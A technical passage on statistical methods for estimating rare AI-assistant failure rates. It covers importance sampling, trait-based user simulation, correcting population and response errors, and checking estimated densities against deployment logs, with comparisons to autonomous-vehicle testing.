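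The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator handles empty groups, which contain no logged histories. Suppose an evaluator sorts a million logged histories and some adversarial ones into 5,000 groups, and 1,000 of the groups contain only adversarial histories. A common fix is to add one to every group's count of logged histories. Each empty group then gets a share of about 1 per million, and together they get about 1,000 per million. If the assistant fails on 1% of the histories in these groups, the groups add about 10 failures per million to the estimate. But if 50 groups contain exactly one logged history, the Good–Turing estimate of the empty groups' combined share is only 50 per million, and they add 0.5 failures per million.

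Estimates of probabilities this small call for caution even when the target distribution is known. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ten open models behave badly under an explicitly defined distribution of prompts, but claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities where it could compare its estimates with direct sampling.

### The precedent in autonomous driving

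Engineers who test autonomous vehicles faced the same problem earlier. Crashes are so rare that ordinary testing could take hundreds of millions of miles, and the probability of a crash depends on how other people nearby drive. The engineers fitted a model of human driving to recorded traffic, used it as the target distribution, and tilted it towards dangerous situations.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers in NGSim, a public dataset of highway traffic. They fitted a normal distribution to the parameters of several such networks, so each draw gave a slightly different driver. The proposal changed how often the simulation used each set of parameters and each starting position. Once these were chosen, the simulated drivers behaved the same way under target and proposal,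 so the probabilities of their individual actions cancelled in the importance weights. The method found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of traffic can be learned from data. The networks in their own version differ partly because each training run turns out differently, and this variation may not match the variation among real drivers.

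Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used frequencies instead to estimate how likely drivers were to take each action. They selected about 186 million data points from two large driving studies in Michigan, all recorded on highways in dry, daylight conditions. They divided these into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes beside one. In each situation, a simulated driver had up to 33 possible actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration. The probability of an action was its frequency among recorded drivers at the same distances and speeds.

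Their proposal changes the behavior of at most one nearby car at a time, and only when that car could endanger the vehicle under test. The weight is the product of the real-to-tilted probability ratios at those moments, because everything else follows the fitted frequencies and cancels out. The proposal altered less than 2% of nearby cars' actions, so the weights stayed manageable. The method needed about 500 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation for one driving system and about 6,000 times fewer for another.

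The driving model of Feng, Yan and colleagues has the same difficulty with zero counts as a model of conversations. It assigns zero probability to any action that never occurred in the recorded data. Its list of actions also stops at a deceleration of 4 meters per second squared, although drivers can brake about twice as hard in an emergency. A crash that happens only when the car ahead brakes harder than this limit can't appear in the estimate, whichever proposal distribution is used.

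In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the dangerous actions. In one experiment, crashes occurred in 0.32% of the tilted tests and 0.000016% of ordinary simulated ones. After weighting, the crash rates agreed. The paper calls its estimates unbiased, meaning they have the same average as estimates from the fitted driving model. The experiment shows that the weighted estimate converges to R̂, but how close R̂ is to R depends on the driving model.

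*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that reproduced ordinary driving accurately but made crashes unrealistically frequent, because its training data contained so few dangerous moments. The researchers added a component that usually corrects a simulated driver who is about to crash but sometimes lets the crash happen. They then adjusted how often it allows crashes to match crash records from a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The final model had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 in reality.

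That agreement comes mostly from the adjustment, so it isn't independent evidence that the model is accurate. The model's realistic distribution of near misses is better evidence. Yan and colleagues also warn that people may drive differently around autonomous vehicles. Users may similarly adapt to a new assistant.

### Why text is harder than traffic

A table of 33 actions covers most of what a highway driver can do in a given second. Feng, Yan and colleagues' vehicles respond to little more than the positions and speeds of other cars, so their model leaves out little that affects a simulated crash. The researchers don't claim to test perception, for example in bad weather. A 15-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, by contrast, has about 10⁷⁰ possible forms. An evaluator can group these into a few dozen categories, such as asking for reassurance or changing the subject, but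 the assistant still reads the exact words. Any wording that the categories leave out can change the failure probability, so group weights can be wrong.

Dangerous moments in traffic are also brief and involve few participants. Feng, Yan and colleagues cite US figures showing that 91.5% of fatal crash injuries in 2018 happened in crashes with one or two vehicles. They prove that if only a few critical variables matter, the variance depends mainly on those variables instead of on the whole simulation. Some assistant failures, such as a harmful reply to a single message, may also be brief and depend on few variables, but others, such as reinforcing a delusion, may develop over twenty turns and depend on all of them.

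Finally, Yan and colleagues could use police crash reports to correct their model where it was least reliable. Most conversational failures produce no such report, and a user whose delusion the assistant endorsed may even be pleased with the answer.

### Estimating the ratio without either density

The weight depends only on the ratio p/q, which an evaluator can estimate directly, for example by training a classifier on equal numbers of logged and test histories. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a test history a 2% chance of coming from the logs, the estimated weight is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. This avoids modeling the probability of text, but it works only where the two sets overlap. If the classifier can almost always tell them apart, there is hardly any data to determine whether a test history's probability should be 0.001 or 0.0001, and that choice changes the weight by a factor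 of ten.

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes ENIGMA, a method that trains a network to estimate the ratio of how often a conversation would occur with a new dialogue system to how often it occurs in logs from other systems. ENIGMA needs neither a model of users nor those systems' probabilities. For 24 flight-booking systems, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with scores from human users, compared with 0.73 for a method that simulated the customer.

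The method still needs logs from similar systems. In a test on 29 systems for casual conversation, the average correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.65 when Jiang and colleagues removed conversations with systems resembling the one being evaluated. They explain that no method can estimate a system's performance accurately from logs if the true ratio is too large. Their scores measure the average quality of conversations, so these correlations are little help in judging how well the method would handle failures that occur a few times in a million.

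## Models that combine user traits with behavior

An evaluator may know how common certain kinds of users are without knowing how probable any particular text is. A trait model puts this knowledge to use by splitting the target density into the frequency of each combination of traits and the behavior of people who have those traits. If g is a combination of traits, such as isolated but not confirmation-seeking, then

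p(h) = Σ P(g) × P(h | g), summed over all combinations.

P(g) is the share of real histories that come from users with traits g. P(h | g) has the same terms as before, except that each user term becomes U(uₜ | g, earlier text). The sum resembles the one over intents, and the traits likewise have to stay fixed throughout a conversation. Counting intents is infeasible because they are free text, but a few traits give a list of combinations short enough to count.

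### Weights that contain only trait frequencies

Suppose the evaluator draws g from a tilted distribution Q(g) and then has a behavior model B write the user's messages. B is usually a language model with a description of the traits in its prompt. If the estimated target density uses the same behavior model, the weight is

[P̂(g) × B(h | g)] / [Q(g) × B(h | g)] = P̂(g)/Q(g).

Every text probability cancels, so the weight doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. In the worked example with four quarters, it ranges from 0.004 to 3.884 whether the user writes two messages or two hundred. By comparison, the probabilities that two versions of UserLM assign to the same 200 user tokens typically differ by a factor of about 10⁵¹.

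The gain in precision depends on how well the traits predict failure. In the worked example, even the best division of tests among the four groups reduced the variance only by a factor of 7.5.

The larger drawback is that the estimate converges to

R̂ = Σ P̂(g) r̂(g),

where r̂(g) is the rate at which the assistant fails with simulated users of type g. As with any simulator whose probabilities cancel, B's errors stay in the estimate, and the weights can neither reveal nor correct them.

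### The wrong people and the wrong responses

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, study panels of simulated consumers and separate two ways in which a panel can mislead. It can contain the wrong mix of people, or the people in it can respond differently from real people with the same characteristics. Applied to failure rates, their decomposition is

R − R̂ = Σ [P(g) − P̂(g)] r(g) + Σ P̂(g) [r(g) − r̂(g)].

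The first sum is the population error and the second is the response error. Better trait frequencies remove the first but leave the second.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example multiplies the trait frequencies as if the traits were independent, and the behavior model also makes users with both traits too quick to object. The assistant then fails with 1 in 400 of these simulated users instead of 1 in 100. The table shows the estimated failures per million for each combination of errors.

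| | True behavior | Simulated behavior |
|---|---|---|
| True trait frequencies | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Frequencies that assume independence | 5.9 | 4.4 |

With both errors, the estimate is 9.3 per million too low. The decomposition attributes 7.8 of this to the population and 1.5 to responses, but correcting the population frequencies alone raises the estimate only to 6.3 per million, which is still 7.5 too low. The panel contained too few of the users affected by the response error, so that error grows from 1.5 to 7.5 when their number is corrected.

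Tigre and Souto find large response errors in real survey data. They used a 2016 US election survey in which 2,286 respondents rated how warmly they felt towards each political party, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with answers from Falcon-40B, an older open model given the same people's profiles. Because the profiles matched, about 97% of the error came from responses. The model rated the Democratic Party 18.7 points too low when it played Democrats and 3.0 points too high when it played Republicans.

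They then used the whole panel to estimate the views of young Democrats, which gave an error of 33.1 points. Reweighting the panel to resemble young Democrats reduced this to 21.6. For older Republicans' views of their own party, reweighting reduced the error from 28.8 to 14.5 points.

### Correcting simulated responses with human ones

Repairing the response error requires outcomes from real people. The method that Tigre and Souto recommend starts with a list of everyone invited to take part. It predicts each person's outcome, with the language model's simulated answer as one of the inputs, and then uses the people who responded to correct the predictions. If m̂ᵢ is the prediction for person i, Yᵢ the true outcome, πᵢ the estimated probability of responding, and Dᵢ is 1 for those who responded and 0 for the rest, the estimate is the average over everyone invited of

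m̂ᵢ + (Dᵢ/πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ).

A respondent who had a one-in-four chance of responding stands for four people, so their prediction error counts four times.

The method is *doubly robust*, meaning its estimate converges to the truth if either the model of who responds or the model of outcomes is correct. Tigre and Souto tested it in four simulated settings, with 2,000 runs for each combination of correct and incorrect models, and in a fifth setting where whether people responded depended on the outcome.

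| Which models are correct | Average error | How often 95% intervals contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Both | at most 0.001 | 95.1% to 95.7% |
| Response model only | 0.003 to 0.030 | 99.4% to 99.9% |
| Outcome model only | at most 0.0004 | 88.2% to 94.2% |
| Neither | 0.060 to 0.271 | 0.1% to 81.3% |
| Both, but responding depends on the outcome | 0.234 | 0% |

The most serious limitation, shown in the last row, is that the method has to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who respond have the same outcomes as those who don't. Tigre and Souto confirmed the problem by hiding some of the real answers in the election survey. The average error was at most 0.03 points when the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded characteristics, but between 5.3 and 5.7 points when it depended on the answer itself.

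This kind of dependence is plausible for conversations with an assistant. Suppose users share half of their ordinary conversations with the developer, but only a tenth of those in which the assistant endorsed a delusion, perhaps out of embarrassment. A true failure rate of 13.8 per million would then appear as 2.8. If people in all four groups behave this way, weighting by traits won't correct the error.

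The correction also needs enough human outcomes to include some failures. At a failure rate of 13.8 per million, a sample of 10,000 real histories has an 87% chance of containing none. If it contains none, every observed outcome is zero, so the correction subtracts roughly the whole prediction and leaves an estimate near zero. The method is more useful for measuring common behavior that leads to failure, such as how often users in each group push back against a bad answer.

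Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply a related correction to ratings of AI systems. They consider cases where the raters are crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, while the system's users might be older patients. Their method also accounts for raters who skip sensitive content. It assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content the same way in both populations. For a behavior model, the equivalent assumption is that an isolated crowdworker paid to chat behaves like an isolated person who turned to the assistant on their own, which seems doubtful.

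### Where trait frequencies come from

Large surveys are one source of trait frequencies. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, tried to match a set of personas to a million people's answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They first had a language model summarize people's social media posts into about 160,000 personas. Another model then answered the questionnaire as each persona.

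The researchers next fitted one kernel density to the human answers and another to the personas' answers. The ratio of the two densities shows which answers are too rare among the personas, and the researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. They then used *optimal transport*, which pairs two sets of points to keep the total distance between partners small. Personas with closer human partners were more likely to enter the final set.

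These steps don't produce proper importance weights. The discarded 30% of personas gave answers that are too common among personas, but some real people also give those answers. Weighting would only make these personas rarer, but discarding them could leave out some kinds of people. The final sampling probabilities depend on distance and aren't proportional to the density ratio, so the result may not converge to the human distribution even with unlimited personas.

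With Qwen2.5-72B playing the aligned personas, their answers to the Big Five questionnaire were on average half as far from the human answers as those of the best existing persona set. But the gain hardly carried over to other questionnaires. Compared with a random selection from the same pool, alignment reduced the average distance by 29% on the Big Five questionnaire and by 5% on three others. An evaluator who cares about users with two particular traits also needs the correlations between traits to be right, and alignment barely improved these. Their average error for the Big Five traits was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the random selection.

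Hu and colleagues matched the answers a language model gave while playing each persona, so the match depends on that model as well as the personas. The answers were also to questionnaires, and Özkan (2026) found in *Distribution-First Population Simulation* that accuracy on surveys carried over only weakly to how simulated people acted.

Even perfect survey frequencies would not match the target density, because surveys count people, including those who never use the assistant, and the failure rate is defined over replies. If isolated people make up 2% of users but send three times as many messages as others, they account for 5.8% of replies. Heavy users may also be the hardest to simulate. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests how well language models predict people's privacy choices, simulations were least accurate for people who use AI often or use many of its features.

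*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) provides some evidence that a mismatch in population matters in practice. It compares personas with the survey groups they are meant to represent. Simulated answers tended to be less accurate when the demographics of the two differed more, with a correlation of 0.63. The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the relationship.

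*Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) draws more directly on conversations. Its method, GroupPersona, labels 12 aspects of user behavior, such as politeness and persistence, in a reference set of conversations. Most exact combinations of the 12 labels are too rare to count reliably, so GroupPersona sorts conversations into groups without the labels that other labels predict, such as short messages when users give commands. A simulator then simulates users from each group as often as that group occurs in the reference set.

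This lowered the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference behavior to 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best alternative. The reference conversations came from Reddit and older dialogue datasets, so the result supports the method but doesn't provide frequencies for an assistant's users. A developer could apply the method to its own logs, which would also count replies instead of people.

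### Behavior given traits

After the evaluator chooses a user's traits, the behavior model has to turn them into messages. Mehri and colleagues trained UserRepGen-4B, a small model that reads a real conversation and describes how the user behaves. It describes the task separately, so an evaluator can combine one person's behavior with another task.

In a test of the descriptions, a simulator used them to recreate conversations, and a language model scored how similar the user's behavior was to the original, from 1 to 10. UserRepGen-4B's descriptions scored 4.95 on average, compared with 3.90 for GPT-5.5's. Across 700 conversations, adding the behavior description to the task lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated behavior from 0.354 to 0.273.

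A trait model needs descriptions of a person that also work in their other conversations. Mehri and colleagues tested this with 147 people who each had at least two conversations. A description of a person's behavior in one conversation made the simulation of another modestly better than a description of a random stranger did. Even a stranger's description was much better than none, so a large part of the benefit comes from making the simulator act less like an assistant.

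The descriptions have another weakness as a model of p, because training made the task descriptions more likely to include requirements and changes of direction from later in the conversation. These details help recreate the original conversation but may reveal how the old assistant replied, which is the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. For example, a person might seem to want constant reassurance only because the old assistant kept offering it.

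Most trait models use much simpler persona prompts, which tend to make people with the same traits too similar. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in a European survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Among the real participants, the profile accounted for 19% of the variance in answers. In the simulations, the profile produced 2.4 times as much variance with GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as much with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet simulated people with the same profile differed from each other much less than real people did. Asking a model the same question repeatedly restored only 12% of the missing individual variation.

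Özkan found a similar effect with personas based on 2,414 real survey participants. When a language model played each persona independently, most of the answers converged on a single default, especially in scenarios that had one normatively correct answer.

Persona prompts can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on US and international surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Simulated differences between groups were typically two to four times too large, and larger models did no better. Asking the models for a probability for each possible answer, instead of a single answer, made the overall distribution much more accurate, but the models still exaggerated the influence of group membership.

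The two errors can change the estimated failure rate in opposite directions. Suppose that in the worked example, among users with both traits, the assistant fails only with the most persistent tenth, and with them 1 time in 10. A behavior model that makes all these users typical would produce no failures among them, and the estimate would fall from 13.8 to 3.8 per million. If the behavior model instead made all isolated users sound desperate, so that the assistant failed with 1 in 1,000 of those who lack the other trait rather than 1 in 10,000, the estimate would rise to 30.9 per million.

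These studies used survey questions, so they don't show how large the errors are in conversation. A simulator can follow its persona reliably and still be wrong, because a real person with a given trait may show the matching behavior much less consistently. In Li, Hao and colleagues' *MatrAIx* (2026), simulated users showed or suppressed an assigned behavior as instructed in 91.5% of 400 trials. Better personas help. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that evolved personas raised the average overlap with real users' behavior from 56% to 79%.

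### Traits that occur together

Surveys often report how common each trait is but not how often two traits occur together. Multiplying the two frequencies is the mistake that led to an estimate that users with both traits account for 0.02% of conversations instead of 0.1%.

The most direct fix is a joint table, which gives the share of every combination of traits. The evaluator could fill it in by labeling a random sample of logged histories. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 from users with both traits, enough to estimate that group's share with a relative standard error of about 10%. The labels have to be very accurate, though. A classifier that wrongly assigned both traits to 1% of the other histories would put the group's share at about 1.1%, eleven times its true value.

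If the evaluator has reliable frequencies for each trait and a small sample that records both, *iterative proportional fitting* can combine them. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) notes that researchers who build artificial populations use it routinely. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people seeking help finds 20 who are isolated and seek confirmation, 80 who are only isolated, 38 who only seek confirmation and 862 with neither trait. Both traits are much more common in this survey than among the assistant's users, of whom 2% are isolated and 1% seek confirmation. The method first multiplies the two isolated groups by a common factor so that they total 2%, and scales the other two groups to total 98%. It then does the same for confirmation-seeking, with totals of 1% and 99%. The second step changes the totals from the first, so the method repeats both. After two rounds,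 the share with both traits is 0.10%, which is correct.

This works because the scaling preserves the *odds ratio*, the product of the "both" and "neither" shares divided by the product of the two single-trait shares. It is 5.7 in the survey and in the true population, while independence implies 1. An equivalent repair is to add an interaction term to a model of the trait frequencies:

log P(g) = a + b₁ × isolated + b₂ × confirmation-seeking + c × isolated × confirmation-seeking.

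Each trait is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and c is the logarithm of the odds ratio, here about 1.7. Assuming independence sets c to zero.

Even a rough value of c improves the estimate. If the survey had given an odds ratio of 3, the estimated share with both traits would be 0.057% and the estimated failure rate 9.5 per million, which is closer to the true rate than 5.9 per million. But if the survey includes nobody with both traits, iterative proportional fitting leaves their share at zero, because it only multiplies the survey's shares by scaling factors. A random sample of 2,000 of the assistant's users would include nobody with both traits about one time in seven.

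Adding traits quickly makes a full table too large. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, while a model with one term for each trait and one for each pair has only 55 terms besides the constant. Li and colleagues take a similar approach to generating personas with 1,290 characteristics. They draw each characteristic given the others it depends on, such as education given age, but include a dependency only if a source reports it directly. Any link between isolation and confirmation-seeking would be missing unless someone had measured it. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) look for such links in a database of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects.

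A *Gaussian copula* does the same for traits measured on a scale. It keeps each trait's distribution and adds correlations between pairs of traits. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses it as a demanding baseline for simulated survey respondents. For any correlation below 1, the chance that someone who is extreme on one trait is equally extreme on the other goes to zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. If severe isolation and severe reassurance-seeking occur together in real users, the copula would therefore make users with both too rare.

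Having a language model invent whole people is a poor substitute for measuring these links. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests how well simulated respondents cover the combinations of answers that real people give. Under its main settings, every language model did worse than both drawing each answer independently and using a Gaussian copula.

The independence error can also occur between traits and tasks. If an evaluator pairs UserRepGen-4B's behavior descriptions with tasks at random, a user who keeps asking for reassurance will be as likely to ask for help with a spreadsheet as with a fear about the neighbors. Drawing the task and the behavior from the same logged conversation avoids this.

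The evaluator needs accurate shares mainly for the combinations where the assistant fails often, because an error in a group's share affects the estimate in proportion to that group's failure rate. They can test all the combinations first and then measure the shares of those with high failure rates. In the worked example, a few thousand tests per group would be enough to identify users with both traits as a high-failure group, whatever share the evaluator had initially assumed for them.

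## Testing a density against real use and bounding its error

The estimated density p̂ may be wrong whether it comes from traits, a simulator or a fitted density. By the bias identity, the bias in the estimated failure rate depends on the average of p̂/p over failing deployment histories. Several routine diagnostics don't depend on that average, so they can look good even when the estimated failure rate is badly off.

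### Checks that a wrong density can pass

Evaluators often check that the weights average about 1. Over draws from q, the average weight is Σ q(h) × p̂(h)/q(h) = Σ p̂(h), which equals 1 for any p̂ that sums to 1 and that q covers. The check can therefore catch a programming mistake or a gap in coverage, but not a p̂ that differs from the true deployment density. In the worked example with four equal quarters, the correct weights are 0.004, 0.076, 0.036 and 3.884. An evaluator who treats the two traits as independent gets 0.0008, 0.0792, 0.0392 and 3.8808. Both sets average exactly 1, but the correct weights give 13.8 failures per million and the others give 5.9.

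The effective sample size has the same blind spot, and so do its variants. The table shows three versions for 10,000 tests.

| Measure | Correct density | Density that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| (Σw)²/Σw² | 2,650 | 2,655 |
| Perplexity of the normalized weights | 2,914 | 2,916 |
| 1 / largest normalized weight | 2,575 | 2,577 |

The wrong density does slightly better on all three. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) explains that such measures use only the weights and ignore where the samples lie. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a low effective sample size indicates a problem, but a high one doesn't imply that the method is working well. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the usual formula rests on too many assumptions to reasonably approximate the true quantity, which compares the variance of ordinary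 sampling with the mean squared error of the weighted estimate. Even an exact value wouldn't help here, because an evaluator who takes p-hat as the target would measure the error from R̂ instead of R.

Held-out perplexity, measured on logged conversations that the model wasn't trained on, depends on p, but ordinary conversations dominate it. Wrongly assuming independence raises the log loss by only 0.00086 nats per conversation. If users write 200 tokens per conversation and the perplexity would otherwise be 4.33, the mistake raises it to 4.33002. A model that makes this mistake could still easily have lower perplexity than one that doesn't. If it predicted ordinary wording better by 0.001 nats per token, its loss would fall by 0.2 nats per conversation, over 200 times the increase from the mistake.

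### Comparing reweighted frequencies with the log

A more useful check picks a feature that the evaluator can recognize in both the tests and the log. Let φ(h) be 1 if a history has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The reweighted frequency in the tests,

(1/n) Σ [p̂(hᵢ)/q(hᵢ)] φ(hᵢ),

converges to the feature's probability under p-hat. Its frequency in the log converges to its real probability in the period the log covers. (Checking the average weight amounts to choosing a feature that every history has, which is why it reveals so little.)

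In the example, the reweighted frequency of users with both traits is 0.02%, so we would expect two such users in a log of 10,000 conversations, but the log will typically contain about ten. If p-hat were right, only about one log in 20,000 would contain ten or more.

The feature has to identify the histories where failures happen, because errors in the density elsewhere, such as in the share of cooking conversations, may be harmless. Nearly all the failures found in the tests come from users with both traits, so an evaluator can read the failing conversations, see what these users have in common, and then count such users in the log.

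A log gives a far more precise estimate of the share of users with both traits than of the failure rate. A million histories include about 1,000 from such users, enough to estimate their share with a relative standard error of about 3%. Replaying all million would produce only about 14 failures, for a relative standard error of about 27%.

Mislabeled histories can hide the problem. If a classifier wrongly assigns both traits to 1% of other histories, it finds the pair in 1.10% of the log and, after reweighting, in 1.02% of the tests, so a fivefold error looks like an 8% error. The evaluator can correct for this by checking a sample of the flagged log histories by hand. Of 1,000 flagged histories, about 91 would really come from users with both traits, which is enough to estimate the pair's true share of the log to within about 10%.

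The log for this check should also be separate from the one used to fit p-hat, and preferably more recent. A density fitted by counting groups will match the counts in its own log exactly, even if usage has since changed.

An evaluator who doesn't know which features to choose can train a classifier to distinguish logged histories from histories sampled from p-hat. Mehri and colleagues did this with descriptions of user behavior, and a simple linear classifier was right 91% to 99.6% of the time for each of their 24 simulators. If the classifier can tell the two apart, the density is wrong somewhere, but passing this test proves little about rare failures. In the worked example, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.08% of the time, yet the estimated failure rate is less than half the true one.

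The result also depends on what information the classifier or comparison uses. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behavior, every simulator appeared close to real users because the texts overlapped so much in vocabulary and subject. When they compared descriptions, the ranking of simulators barely changed between 50 and 2,000 clusters. But a group that makes up 0.1% of real conversations would contribute only about five of the 5,000 they used for each task.

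### Recalibrating to log counts

Once the evaluator has reliable counts, correcting the density is simple. The probability of every history in group g is multiplied by the ratio of the group's share of the log to its share under p-hat:

p̂_new(h) = p̂(h) × P_log(g)/P̂(g).

In the example, this multiplies the weights of users with both traits by 5, those of isolated users by 0.96, those of confirmation-seeking users by 0.92 and those of everyone else by 1.0008. The evaluator can apply these factors to tests already run. The estimate rises from 5.9 to 13.8 per million, and random variation in a log of a million histories adds a standard error of only 0.3 per million. If the evaluator counts only the group with both traits and scales everyone else down to compensate, the estimate is 13.9 per million.

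Of all the densities that match the counts, the recalibrated one is the closest to the original in KL divergence. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) gives the general form. To match the frequencies of several features φ₁, φ₂, …, which may overlap, it multiplies the density by exp(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …) and rescales the result to sum to 1. Matching only the share of users with both traits requires an α of about 1.6, the logarithm of 5.

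Smith and colleagues use this result to retrain generative models to produce samples in the right proportions. Retraining is harder than changing importance weights, especially for rare groups. In a simulated test, the goal was to halve the share of one kind of sample. Retraining removed 80% to 90% of the error when that share was 1%, but only about half when it was 0.1%, the share of users with both traits in the worked example. Each training batch had 100 samples, so at 0.1% most batches contained none of that kind.

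Retraining can also have side effects. After Smith and colleagues adjusted an image model to produce six wild animals in more equal numbers, about 8% of its images showed animals outside the intended class. They also retrained a language model to balance men and women across professions in children's stories. Of six professions left out of the training, four became more balanced and two became less so. An evaluator who only needs a corrected failure rate can avoid such effects by changing the importance weights instead of the simulator.

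### Errors inside a group

Matching a group's share doesn't make the probabilities within the group right. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) shows this for weights estimated from samples of two distributions. Even when the closest-in-KL method matches the frequency of every set in a large collection, the average weight it gives to real examples from one of those sets can be too small or too large by an arbitrary factor.

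They also argue that no efficient method can, in general, get the weight of every point right. Their argument uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a uniformly random one. Relative to the uniform distribution, the correct weight of a uniformly random string is 1, while that of a string from the generator is extremely large. An efficient method given only samples can't distinguish the two cases.

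Their remedy is to divide the histories into regions of constant weight and require the weight to be right for each test set within each region. An evaluator would apply this by checking more features inside the dangerous group. Suppose the assistant fails only with the most persistent tenth of users who have both traits, and fails with them 1 time in 10. If p-hat makes these persistent users 2% of the group instead of 10%, the estimate is only 5.8 per million even after the evaluator has corrected the group's total share. The log contains about 100 histories from persistent users, so a second count can correct their share to within about 10% of its true value.

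The evaluator can also use the log to test simulated behavior directly. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 400 simulated histories from users with both traits, but on 1 in 100 real ones. If the simulated rate were correct, replaying the 1,000 logged histories from this group would produce 2.5 failures on average, and 10 or more less than once in 3,000 attempts. The replay will actually produce about 10. The evaluator can then have the assistant answer each logged history many times and use the resulting failure rate in place of the simulated one. The correction using human outcomes also becomes more practical in such a group, because a modest sample contains some failures. However, an older assistant wrote the earlier replies in these histories, so the test doesn't cover changes in how the new assistant leads up to a failure.

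### Commoner failures as a test

Another way to test p̂ is to forecast the rates of failures common enough to measure in real use. For each type of failure, the ratio of the forecast to the true rate is the average of p̂/p over the histories where that type occurs, so the forecast tests p̂ only on those histories. The table compares true rates with forecasts from the density that assumes independence.

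| Type of failure | True rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% with every user | 5% | 5% |
| 20% with users who have both traits, 1% with others | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| 50% with users who have both traits, 0.1% with others | 0.150% | 0.110% |
| The rare failure | 13.8 per million | 5.9 per million |

The first two forecasts are very accurate, but they hardly test the share of users with both traits. The third type of failure, which does test it, might be a milder form of the rare one, such as offering reassurance without any grounds. In 100,000 logged replies, the evaluator would find about 150 such failures instead of the predicted 110, a gap of more than three standard errors. An accurate forecast of a more common failure is therefore evidence that the forecast of a rarer one is accurate only if both failures happen on the same kinds of histories.

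Published comparisons don't establish this. Williams and colleagues report that in OpenAI's validation after release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of the behaviors were hundreds of times as common as others, so even rough forecasts would give a high correlation. The DIAL simulator matched an overall problem rate of about 3%, but this mostly tests ordinary sessions.

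The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues don't test the density, because they extrapolate from one set of queries to another from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could use beta test data to partly address a mismatch between test and real queries, but acknowledge that this wouldn't handle changes over time.

### Scoring estimates of rare rates

An evaluator needs a score to compare several densities on the more common failures. Williams and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of the observed counts, which is a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the true rate. But it gives most weight to common behaviors. Predicting half the true rate worsens the score 100 times as much, on average, when the true rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3 per 100,000.

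One category can therefore change which forecast scores better. In the registered analysis of GPT-5.4, a transcription error put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation scored better on average across 20 categories than a forecast of no change. With the correct figure, it scored worse, although neither difference was statistically significant.

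The July 2026 paper by Parulekar and Liu proposes a score designed for rare events, the shifted-power Bregman loss. For a true rate R and an estimate R̂, it is

R^(α−2) × ∫ (t − R)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = R to t = R̂.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the true rate as t moves from the true rate to the estimate, giving more weight to values of t near zero. The factor in front keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same at every true rate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 1.5, underestimating by some factor gives about the same loss as overestimating by that factor, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used.

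Suppose the true rate is 13.8 per million, and one density gives 5.9 while another gives 40. The table shows their losses, ignoring ε.

| Estimate per million | Error | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 2.3 times too low | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 2.9 times too high | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The better density depends on α, so the evaluator should choose α before seeing the results. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal in their experiments on small language models. Their own estimation method won or tied when α was 1.5, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when α was 2. The direction of errors is also worth reporting separately. When Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous query in a large set, their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a fitted normal distribution.

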